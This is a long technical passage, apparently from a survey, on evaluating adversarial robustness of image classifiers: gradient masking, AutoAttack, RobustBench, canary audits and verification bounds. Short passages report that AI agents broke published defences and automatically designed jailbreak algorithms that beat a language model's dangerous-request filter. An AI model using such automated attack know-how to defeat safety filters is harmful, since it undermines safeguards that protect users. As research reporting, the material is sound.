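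Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in every earlier program that was supposed to compute exact gradients. For example, rounding errors made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification. They corrected the gradients, then tested two well-known purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Each purifier made ten randomly cleaned copies of each image.

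| Defence | Attack | All ten copies correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | none | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure | stand-in gradients | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | none | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP | stand-in gradients | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | corrected gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Better gradients and more draws each lower the measured accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues tested one cleaned copy, as was the older practice, corrected gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05%, even with far fewer attack steps. When they re-ran the DiffHammer attack with corrected gradients and required all ten copies to be classified correctly, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16%.

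The two groups disagree about expectation over transformation (EOT). Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws is a poor compromise and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reply that ordinary averaging works once the gradients are computed correctly. Under majority voting, Wang's selective attack beat Kassis's attack by only three images on DiffPure and did much worse on GDMP. Under the all-ten rule, the selective attack did better on DiffPure by 18 images, which Kassis and colleagues attribute to random variation.

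Purification with a majority vote retains some robustness to changes within the budget. DiffPure's 39.45% is roughly the level of the 2017 Madry network, though with 256 images the sampling error is about six points either way. A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, did worse. It generates a new image from pure noise, using the incoming image only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.67%, but their evaluation did not compute the gradients through that guidance, because standard software disables the necessary calculation by default. With that fixed, and with 128 draws, majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%, and 2.73% of images survived every draw.

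Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. These changes left both purifiers at or below 3.13%, even with a majority vote. Because the threat model is different, the result does not lower the bound at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) repeated this type of attack and measured 0.0% for two standard purifiers. The new purifier it introduced held up substantially better in its developers' own tests.

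### Masking by accident in TRADES

Masking can occur even with common defences. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a number β times the difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on an attacked copy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave the following results.

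| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Black-box attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which has about half the other's robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under the black-box attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Larger batches and lower learning rates also reduced the risk of instability, while datasets with more classes increased it.

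Li and colleagues argue that the second term rewards the network for keeping its outputs similar under the training attack. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by making its gradients so erratic that the attack fails. During unstable periods, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. Some runs later recovered without intervention. They recommend monitoring how well the attack converges during training, and adding random noise to the images when it converges badly.

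### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious, because each contradicts something that must hold, or nearly always holds, when the attack is working.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | More steps should allow a better search. The longer attack is probably stuck or badly tuned. |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The gradients are probably misleading. |
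| An unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to 0% | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Any survivor is a failure of the search. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed | The gradients are giving worse guidance than chance. |
| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | The larger set contains every image in the smaller one, plus many more. The search is not using the extra room. |

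The two-input network with c = 1.5 illustrates two of these tests. PGD from (−0.5, 0) gives the same margin of 1.5 whatever the budget, so running it with an unlimited budget shows that the attack is at fault. Random sampling also shows this, since about one point in seven in the allowed square is an adversarial example. In a real image, with thousands of dimensions, adversarial examples are usually far too rare for random sampling to find, so that test detects only severe masking.

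The black-box comparison has been especially useful. It exposes the unstable TRADES run and would have exposed the Atzmon case, where accuracy was 47.99% under a black-box attack but 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack. Even so, a model that passes all five tests may still be masking its gradients, and Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case.

### Who tests the defence

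The people who propose a defence usually run the attacks on it. They have good reason to investigate a bug that makes their method look bad, but a bug that weakens the attack raises the reported robustness without producing an error message. Athalye and colleagues point out that defenders also have a harder task than critics, who need only one attack that works. Croce and Hein found flawed evaluations even where researchers had tried to follow published guidelines, and concluded that it is very difficult to judge a new defence without an independent test.

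Researchers get little credit for independently testing published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They note that researchers typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so critics tend to publish only when they can break eight or ten at once. Until then, the originally reported robustness figure stands. The code is also often unusable. Of 211 defence papers with public code, they could reproduce only 46, and most of the rest still did not run after a few hours of work.

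Critics also have an incentive to report low numbers, and some of their choices can make a defence look weaker than it would be in use, such as requiring the model to classify all ten cleaned copies of an image correctly. If the model is deterministic, outsiders can check whether the altered images fool it. Robustness has also been overstated for chat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

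### Can AI agents do the testing?

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, independent testing would take much less work. AutoAdvExBench measures how close they are to doing this. It contains 51 real implementations of defences, taken from those 46 papers, and 24 simplified versions that Google wrote for a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

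General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four stages: get the defence running, obtain usable gradients, try a one-step attack and extend that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. The cost was about $0.50 to $4 per defence, depending on the model.

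Old software caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Gradient masking caused other failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that added up the pixel values. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

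Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested newer models for the version they presented at ICML that July.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models score nearly the same on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real ones. Scores on simplified defences are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can evaluate research code. Breaking an implementation also doesn't necessarily refute the paper behind it, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

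These appear to be the newest published scores on the benchmark. Language models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so current agents would probably break more defenses.

The clearest 2026 evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of existing attack algorithms, their past results and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote and tested new algorithms without human help, adding each to the library for later rounds. The best outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one model built to screen out dangerous requests, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of test cases that the agents had not seen during development, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms. Agents can thus improve attacks when they have working code and a reliable score. Tramèr and colleagues' claim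 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. However, *Claudini* did not test whether agents can get an unfamiliar image defence to run and yield useful gradients, which is where the AutoAdvExBench agents most often failed.

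## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Tailoring an attack to each defence takes expert time, and results can't be compared directly when evaluators tailor their attacks differently. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, instead runs four fixed attacks with no settings to tune and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model in its rankings for norm-bounded attacks, so the entries in each table are comparable.

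### Setting the step size automatically

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. APGD also uses momentum, combining 75% of the step computed from the current gradient with 25% of the previous move.

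At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After each halving, the search continues from the best image it has found. In a run of 100 steps, Croce and Hein's formula puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals let the search range over the whole allowed set, and the short later ones refine the best result. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels. If 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops to 8 levels for the next 19 steps. The second condition breaks the endless cycles that Doldo and colleagues later documented in ordinary PGD.

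Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. The strongest single version of PGD lowered accuracy to 54.84% on average, and APGD lowered it to 54.00%. Changing the loss as well had a larger effect, bringing the average down to 48.53%.

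### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

AutoAttack first runs APGD on cross-entropy, which can fail when a network's scores are very large. It then runs APGD on the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid that failure:

L = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class and z_t is the score of the wrong class the attack targets. The other three terms are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss becomes positive when the target class scores higher than the correct one.

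Multiplying every score by a positive number a and then adding b doesn't change the loss. The numerator becomes a(z_y − z_t), because b cancels in the subtraction. The denominator is also multiplied by a, because b cancels when the average is subtracted from the highest score. The two factors of a then cancel in the fraction.

If the horse picture, which scores 4.1 for horse and 3.6 for deer, has next-highest scores of 2.1 and 1.1, the loss with deer as the target is −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −50/250 = −0.2, but it raises the margin from 0.5 to 50 and makes the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish.

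The untargeted DLR loss divides the margin by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ and negates the result. If the targeted loss used the same denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the image was correctly classified and the target class ranked third. The loss would then stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The targeted loss avoids this by replacing z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth scores.

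AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes in turn, choosing those with the highest scores on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves 90 untried on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even so, the targeted version was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models across the three datasets.

### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed budget as APGD does. The evaluator then checks whether that change fits the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The original version considers all the wrong classes at once and needs a gradient for each, which takes too much memory and time when there are hundreds of classes. AutoAttack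 therefore uses a targeted version, again with nine targets.

FAB uses the gradients of the scores rather than of a loss, so it can succeed where a cross-entropy attack fails. On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack had barely lowered accuracy, but FAB lowered it to 40.73%.

Square Attack, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the network's scores closer to an error. In the two-input network with c = 1.5, a gradient attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, whatever its step size. A random search over the corners of the allowed square would find an adversarial example on half its tries, because two of the four corners lie on the right-hand edge.

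The settings are the same for every model. APGD runs for 100 steps on cross-entropy without random restarts, then for 100 steps on each of the nine DLR targets. FAB also runs for 100 steps per target, and Square Attack runs once with 5,000 queries. *RobustBench* runs the attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

The four attacks fail on different models. Croce and Hein found that APGD on cross-entropy fell as much as 89 percentage points behind the best of the other attacks on a single model. The largest shortfall was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD on the targeted DLR loss. If an evaluator could run only one attack, the targeted DLR version would be the safest choice.

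### What the 2020 evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. AutoAttack's result for the remaining model was 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from an attack that used much more compute, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

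The table gives the full results for three of the models. Classifiers tolerate much larger changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so its budget is 0.3 of the brightness scale. Bilateral adversarial training is a defence from 2019.

| | Madry network, CIFAR-10 | Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Madry network, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.3 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 92.80% | 98.53% |
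| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 59.09% | 90.57% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 33.61% | 90.57% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 31.19% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 64.22% | 88.56% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 29.35% | 88.50% |
| Published figure | 47.04% | 58.6% | 89.62% |

In the middle column, APGD on cross-entropy comes within half a point of the published figure, so anyone who repeated the evaluation with that attack alone would have confirmed a number twice as high as AutoAttack's. The four attacks together also do almost two points better than FAB, the strongest of them on this model, because they don't all break the same images. On MNIST, only Square Attack gets below the published figure. It did so on all nine MNIST models in the study, but on only eight of the other 40.

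Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with a modified version of AutoAttack. They averaged gradients over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can return them to the correct class. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all nine models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for seven of them.

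Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Because the test is fixed, developers know which four attacks it contains and can, deliberately or not, design a defence that hampers only those.

### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench deals with this weakness partly by only accepting models that meet three conditions, each of which excludes a type of defence that standard attacks handle badly.

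- **Its gradients must not generally be zero.** Otherwise an evaluator needs gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a substitute gradient made for that particular defence.
- **It must be deterministic.** Randomness disturbs attacks both with and without gradients, and robust accuracy would need another definition.
- **It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need losses designed by hand.

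The second condition rules out diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing. *RobustBench* says that defences breaking these conditions often just obstruct attacks, but it exempts methods with provable guarantees from this criticism. The leaderboard accepts deterministic models with proofs, and the CIFAR-10 table contains one, ranked by its attack result.

*RobustBench* acknowledges that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and says they will be lifted if reliable standard tests appear. A high rank therefore means a model did well among those that AutoAttack can evaluate fairly. A defence missing from the leaderboard may be either weak or ineligible.

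Entrants must have a public paper and share the model's weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it. Anyone may submit a stronger attack. If it succeeds on more images, the lower accuracy goes into a "best known" column, which determines the ranking.

AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the three gradient attacks achieved.

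### The highest score on CIFAR-10

In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy was 66.56% in March 2021, and a model trained with 50 million synthetic images raised it to 70.69% in 2023, so the total gain over three years was about seven points.

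No newer model appears to have joined the table since. A May 2026 copy of the project's documentation lists the same leaders. When Bunzel (2026) collected the data again in July for *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024. The top score is the best among submitted models only, and better models may exist elsewhere.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) replaces the last stage of the Bartoldson network with a classifier that compares the network's internal features for an image with a typical set of features for each class. Wang reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under the same attacks, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

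That result needs independent testing. Wang acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients and evaluates it with a new procedure. The procedure creates adversarial images using two smoother stand-ins for the model, then adds Square Attack. The typical features also depend partly on the other images in the batch, so an image's label can change when those images change. A standard threat model, in which the attacker alters a single image, does not cover this. The claimed 2.3-point gain is about the size of an earlier gain on the same network that disappeared under a better attack.

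### Where AutoAttack gave too high a figure

That earlier gain came from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a trained network to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average. The modified Bartoldson network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. But flattening the features leaves attacks with little gradient information. When evaluators ran APGD with a smooth substitute for the missing gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

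| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known figure | Network it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the Bartoldson network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a network from 2023 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | — |

The neural ODE defence, from 2021, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Evaluators attacked the underlying network without the block, then fed the resulting images to the complete model. This attack and AutoAttack together lowered accuracy by seven points. In the first three rows, a method that appeared to improve a robust network left it less robust, according to the best available attacks. MeanSparse shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench corrects its score from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the original network's 42.66%.

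For k-winners-take-all, the maintainers simply gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack had already revealed most of the overestimate in the published figure of 52.4%, but its own estimate was still more than twice the best known one. This case led the maintainers to introduce the warning. The CIFAR-10 table shows it for k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE, but not for MeanSparse. The warning depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks, so it misses defences that impede both.

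Ordinary adversarially trained networks have needed much smaller corrections. On the CIFAR-10 table, stronger attacks have lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack, MALT, lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points. AutoAttack therefore gives a good estimate of the best attack result for this type of model, but a less reliable one for models with unusual components.

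For many entries, including the first, the "best known" column repeats the AutoAttack figure. This can mean that stronger attacks didn't lower the score further, or that nobody submitted one. Outdated scores also persist elsewhere. For example, Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%.

### Other kinds of change

A score at 8/255 in the maximum norm covers only changes of that type. The project's documentation gives an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of image damage, so the fog result is an exception, but the leaderboard score doesn't show it.

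*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested this systematically with deliberate attacks. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, making 2,880 evaluations. The attacks included changes bounded in three norms, colour shifts, small pixel displacements, elastic distortions and alterations to the compressed JPEG data.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they compared each model with a specialist, a small network trained against the attack in question:

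competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

If the specialist keeps 50% accuracy and the model keeps 30%, the ratio is 60. The best average over all 180 combinations was 67.76, for a model trained against three norms at once. But when Dai and colleagues scored each model by its worst combination, the highest ratio was 3.30. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model with that ratio had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes.

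The worst-case figure is severe because a single combination of attack and strength determines it. The study also predates the models now at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. Still, the weakness extended beyond a single unusual test. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist, and even the best model against elastic distortions averaged a ratio of only 38.48.

Design choices that raise a RobustBench score did not reliably help here. Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes against a measure of visual similarity, and the two smaller networks generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average and left the worst ratio about the same.

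Average robust accuracy under the maximum norm can also hide poor results on individual classes. *RobustBench* reports that robust accuracy varies widely between classes and is particularly low for deer. The differences tend to shrink as overall robustness rises, though some training methods increase them.

### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but does not show what a good ordinary classifier achieves. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model on the dataset and then against an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

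| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column better estimates how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models with a match, and the ordinary scores come from published papers with different training methods. Restricting the first row to the 41 exact matches changes the average only slightly, to −7.92 points.

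The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models at 8/255 average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%. The Bartoldson network mislabels 6.3% of unaltered images, nearly 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, as undefended networks nearly always do at 8/255, and the robust one keeps 73.71%. If a share q of all images is under attack, the two models make equally many mistakes when

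99.50(1 − q) = 93.68(1 − q) + 73.71q

which gives a q of about 7%. Below that share, the robust model makes more mistakes overall. An operator might still prefer it where a few successful attacks would do more harm than many ordinary errors.

Some developers combine two networks to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 table, mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19% and its best known robust accuracy is 69.71%. Compared with the Bartoldson network, it scores 1.5 points higher on unaltered images and four points lower under attack.

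### Planted inputs and the worst case

A robust accuracy of 50% also doesn't show how easily attacks succeed on the most vulnerable images. Jung and Szyller tried to expose such weaknesses by borrowing a technique from privacy research, in which an auditor plants special examples, called canaries, in the training data and later tests how the model handles them.

In their main experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network by Madry's method after changing the labels of 1% of the training images, or 500 images. They left the pictures alone and gave each one the label of the wrong class that an earlier network had scored highest. To choose the images, they estimated the lowest margin that an attacker could reach:

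estimated lowest margin = m(x) − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of m at x)

This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used for linear models. Jung and Szyller picked the 500 images with the lowest estimates.

After training, the network gave the false label to 337 of the canaries (67.40%). The auditors then ran 20 steps of PGD on those 337, looking for a change within 8/255 that would restore the correct label. They succeeded on 91.10%, whereas a conventional attack on ordinary test images that the network had labelled correctly succeeded on only 36.82%. A budget of 4/255 was enough to restore the correct label for 61.13% of the 337 canaries.

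The two percentages measure different things. An attack on an ordinary image has to push the network away from a correct answer that thousands of similar training images support, while an attack on a canary has to push it back towards the correct answer. The network learned the canary's false label as an exception to the pattern in similar images, which helps explain why a small change can undo it.

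Jung and Szyller's comparisons suggest that the false labels matter even without careful selection. With TRADES, they also planted canaries that were randomly chosen images with random wrong labels. The attack recovered 52.27% of the canaries that the network had learned, though there were only 88 of these, compared with 38.78% of ordinary images. Choosing the images by estimated margin and using the runner-up label raised recovery to 64.29%.

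They also conclude that defences with similar robust accuracy can differ markedly under the audit. Much of that difference depends on the denominator of the recovery rate, which includes only the canaries that each network learned.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Canaries learned, of 500 | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 337 | 91.10% | 61% |
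| MART | 52.72% | 403 | 88.59% | 71% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 490 | 64.29% | 63% |

The Madry network looks far weaker than the TRADES network on the learned canaries alone, but the two are almost equal on all 500. The TRADES network learned nearly every false label, including some that the Madry network may have resisted because they were especially hard to fit, so the two networks' recovery rates on learned canaries describe different sets of images.

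Real training sets contain mislabelled and unusual examples, which a network may also learn as exceptions. The audit's results suggest that the network's predictions on such examples would be fragile even if its average robustness looked good. They do not imply that 91% of ordinary images are breakable, and Jung and Szyller say they draw no conclusion from the audit about an average sample. They also ran the audit on two certified defences. The canaries had much smaller certified regions than ordinary images, but no attack succeeded inside those regions.

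An evaluator can also look for the ordinary images that are easiest to attack, without planting anything. For comparison, Jung and Szyller attacked ordinary images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and recorded the smallest budget that succeeded for each. FAB gives similar information in a single run because it searches for the smallest damaging change. The RobustBench table gives only the total at the full budget, so it would not distinguish two networks that both score 50% at 8/255, even if most failures in one occur at 2/255 and most in the other at 7/255.

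## Formal verification and certified training

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on true robust accuracy, and raising the lower bound requires proofs. Verifiers search for these proofs on trained networks, while certified training produces networks for which proofs are easier to find.

### The verification problem

For an image x with correct class y, a verifier has to show that the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed set is positive:

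m\* = min over δ in S and i ≠ y of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ) ] > 0

Let S be the set of allowed changes to an input, z_i the score of class i, and y the correct class. Let m\* be the smallest value, over all changes in S, of z_y minus the highest wrong-class score. Any lower bound on m\* above zero proves that no change in S alters a correct prediction. On CIFAR-10, a verifier can compute this bound by solving nine problems, one for each wrong class.

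A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it always determines whether an input is robust, given enough time. These properties are independent. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but not complete, while an attack that reported the lowest margin it found as a guarantee would be unsound.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Each ReLU in a network is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds the lowest margin among the inputs that produce those states. But a large network can have too many combinations of states to check one by one. The two-input network has two ReLUs and so four combinations, while a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

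*Reluplex* (2017) stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether the allowed set contains an input that produces a given kind of output, such as a wrong label. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this problem is in NP. A short proof of a "yes" answer lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and a linear program checks whether some allowed input matches the list and produces such an output.

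To show that the question is as hard as anything in NP, researchers translate logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the solver has to make all the clauses true at once. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) builds the network from two small parts:

- The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) represents a clause. If all three inputs are 0 (false), it gives 0. If at least one is 1 (true), it gives 1. For a negated statement, the network uses 1 − r in place of r.
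- The expression ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 keeps an input from taking a value between true and false. It gives 0 when r is exactly 0 or 1, and a negative number anywhere in between.

The allowed inputs are all those with values from 0 to 1. An input that makes every clause expression 1 and every other expression 0 solves the 3SAT puzzle, so a program that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

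*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) finds flaws in how the original proofs represent true and false as real numbers, but reports no reason to doubt the result. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves the matching result for robustness, that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at an input is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which in this case is an adversarial example. No known method gives every robust input a short proof of robustness.

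These results describe the worst case, and many real cases are easier. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative across the allowed set, the verifier has only one state to consider. The Reluplex algorithm exploits this. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it first solves the linear part of the problem with the ReLUs set aside, then uses the resulting bounds to find ReLUs that can only be in one state. It splits into cases only when it has to. Its developers used it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

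### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to calculate a lower bound. It works out the range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Take the two-input network with c = 3:

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With the same allowed square as before, the true worst margin is 1, so the input is robust.

1. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1.
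2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference x₁ − x₂.
3. Each ReLU turns the range from −2 to 2 into a range from 0 to 2.
4. The margin is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

The bound is correct, but it allows a negative margin, so it doesn't prove robustness. Both ReLUs can give 2 only if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the square. IBP misses this because it tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on one another. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) illustrate IBP on 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which has only one ReLU, so no such conflict arises and IBP's lower bound of 0 is exact.

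### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above or below it over the range in question. For z between −2 and 2,

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2

The line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, where the values are 0 and 2, and lies furthest above it at z = 0, where the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0. Substituting the line for both ReLUs gives

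m(x) ≥ 3 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2

The x₂ terms cancel, which leaves

m(x) ≥ 1 − x₁

Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least 0. This bound is 1 higher than the interval bound, but it is still not a proof, because a margin of 0 would be a tie between the two classes. With c = 3.1, the bound would be 0.1 and the proof would succeed.

Different lines would not help. At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1. Any straight line that stays above the ReLU from −2 to 2 is at least 1.5 at that input, so two such lines subtract at least 3 from the margin. The remaining error comes from bounding the two ReLUs separately.

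In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, substituting lines layer by layer until the margin's lower bound is a linear function of the image. As for any linear model, the lowest value of this bound is its value at the unaltered image minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. In this example, that is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.

When a ReLU raises the margin, the verifier bounds it with a line from below instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN, a later version, uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the highest bound. The two-input network has no slopes to adjust, because both its ReLUs lower the margin.

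### Branch and bound

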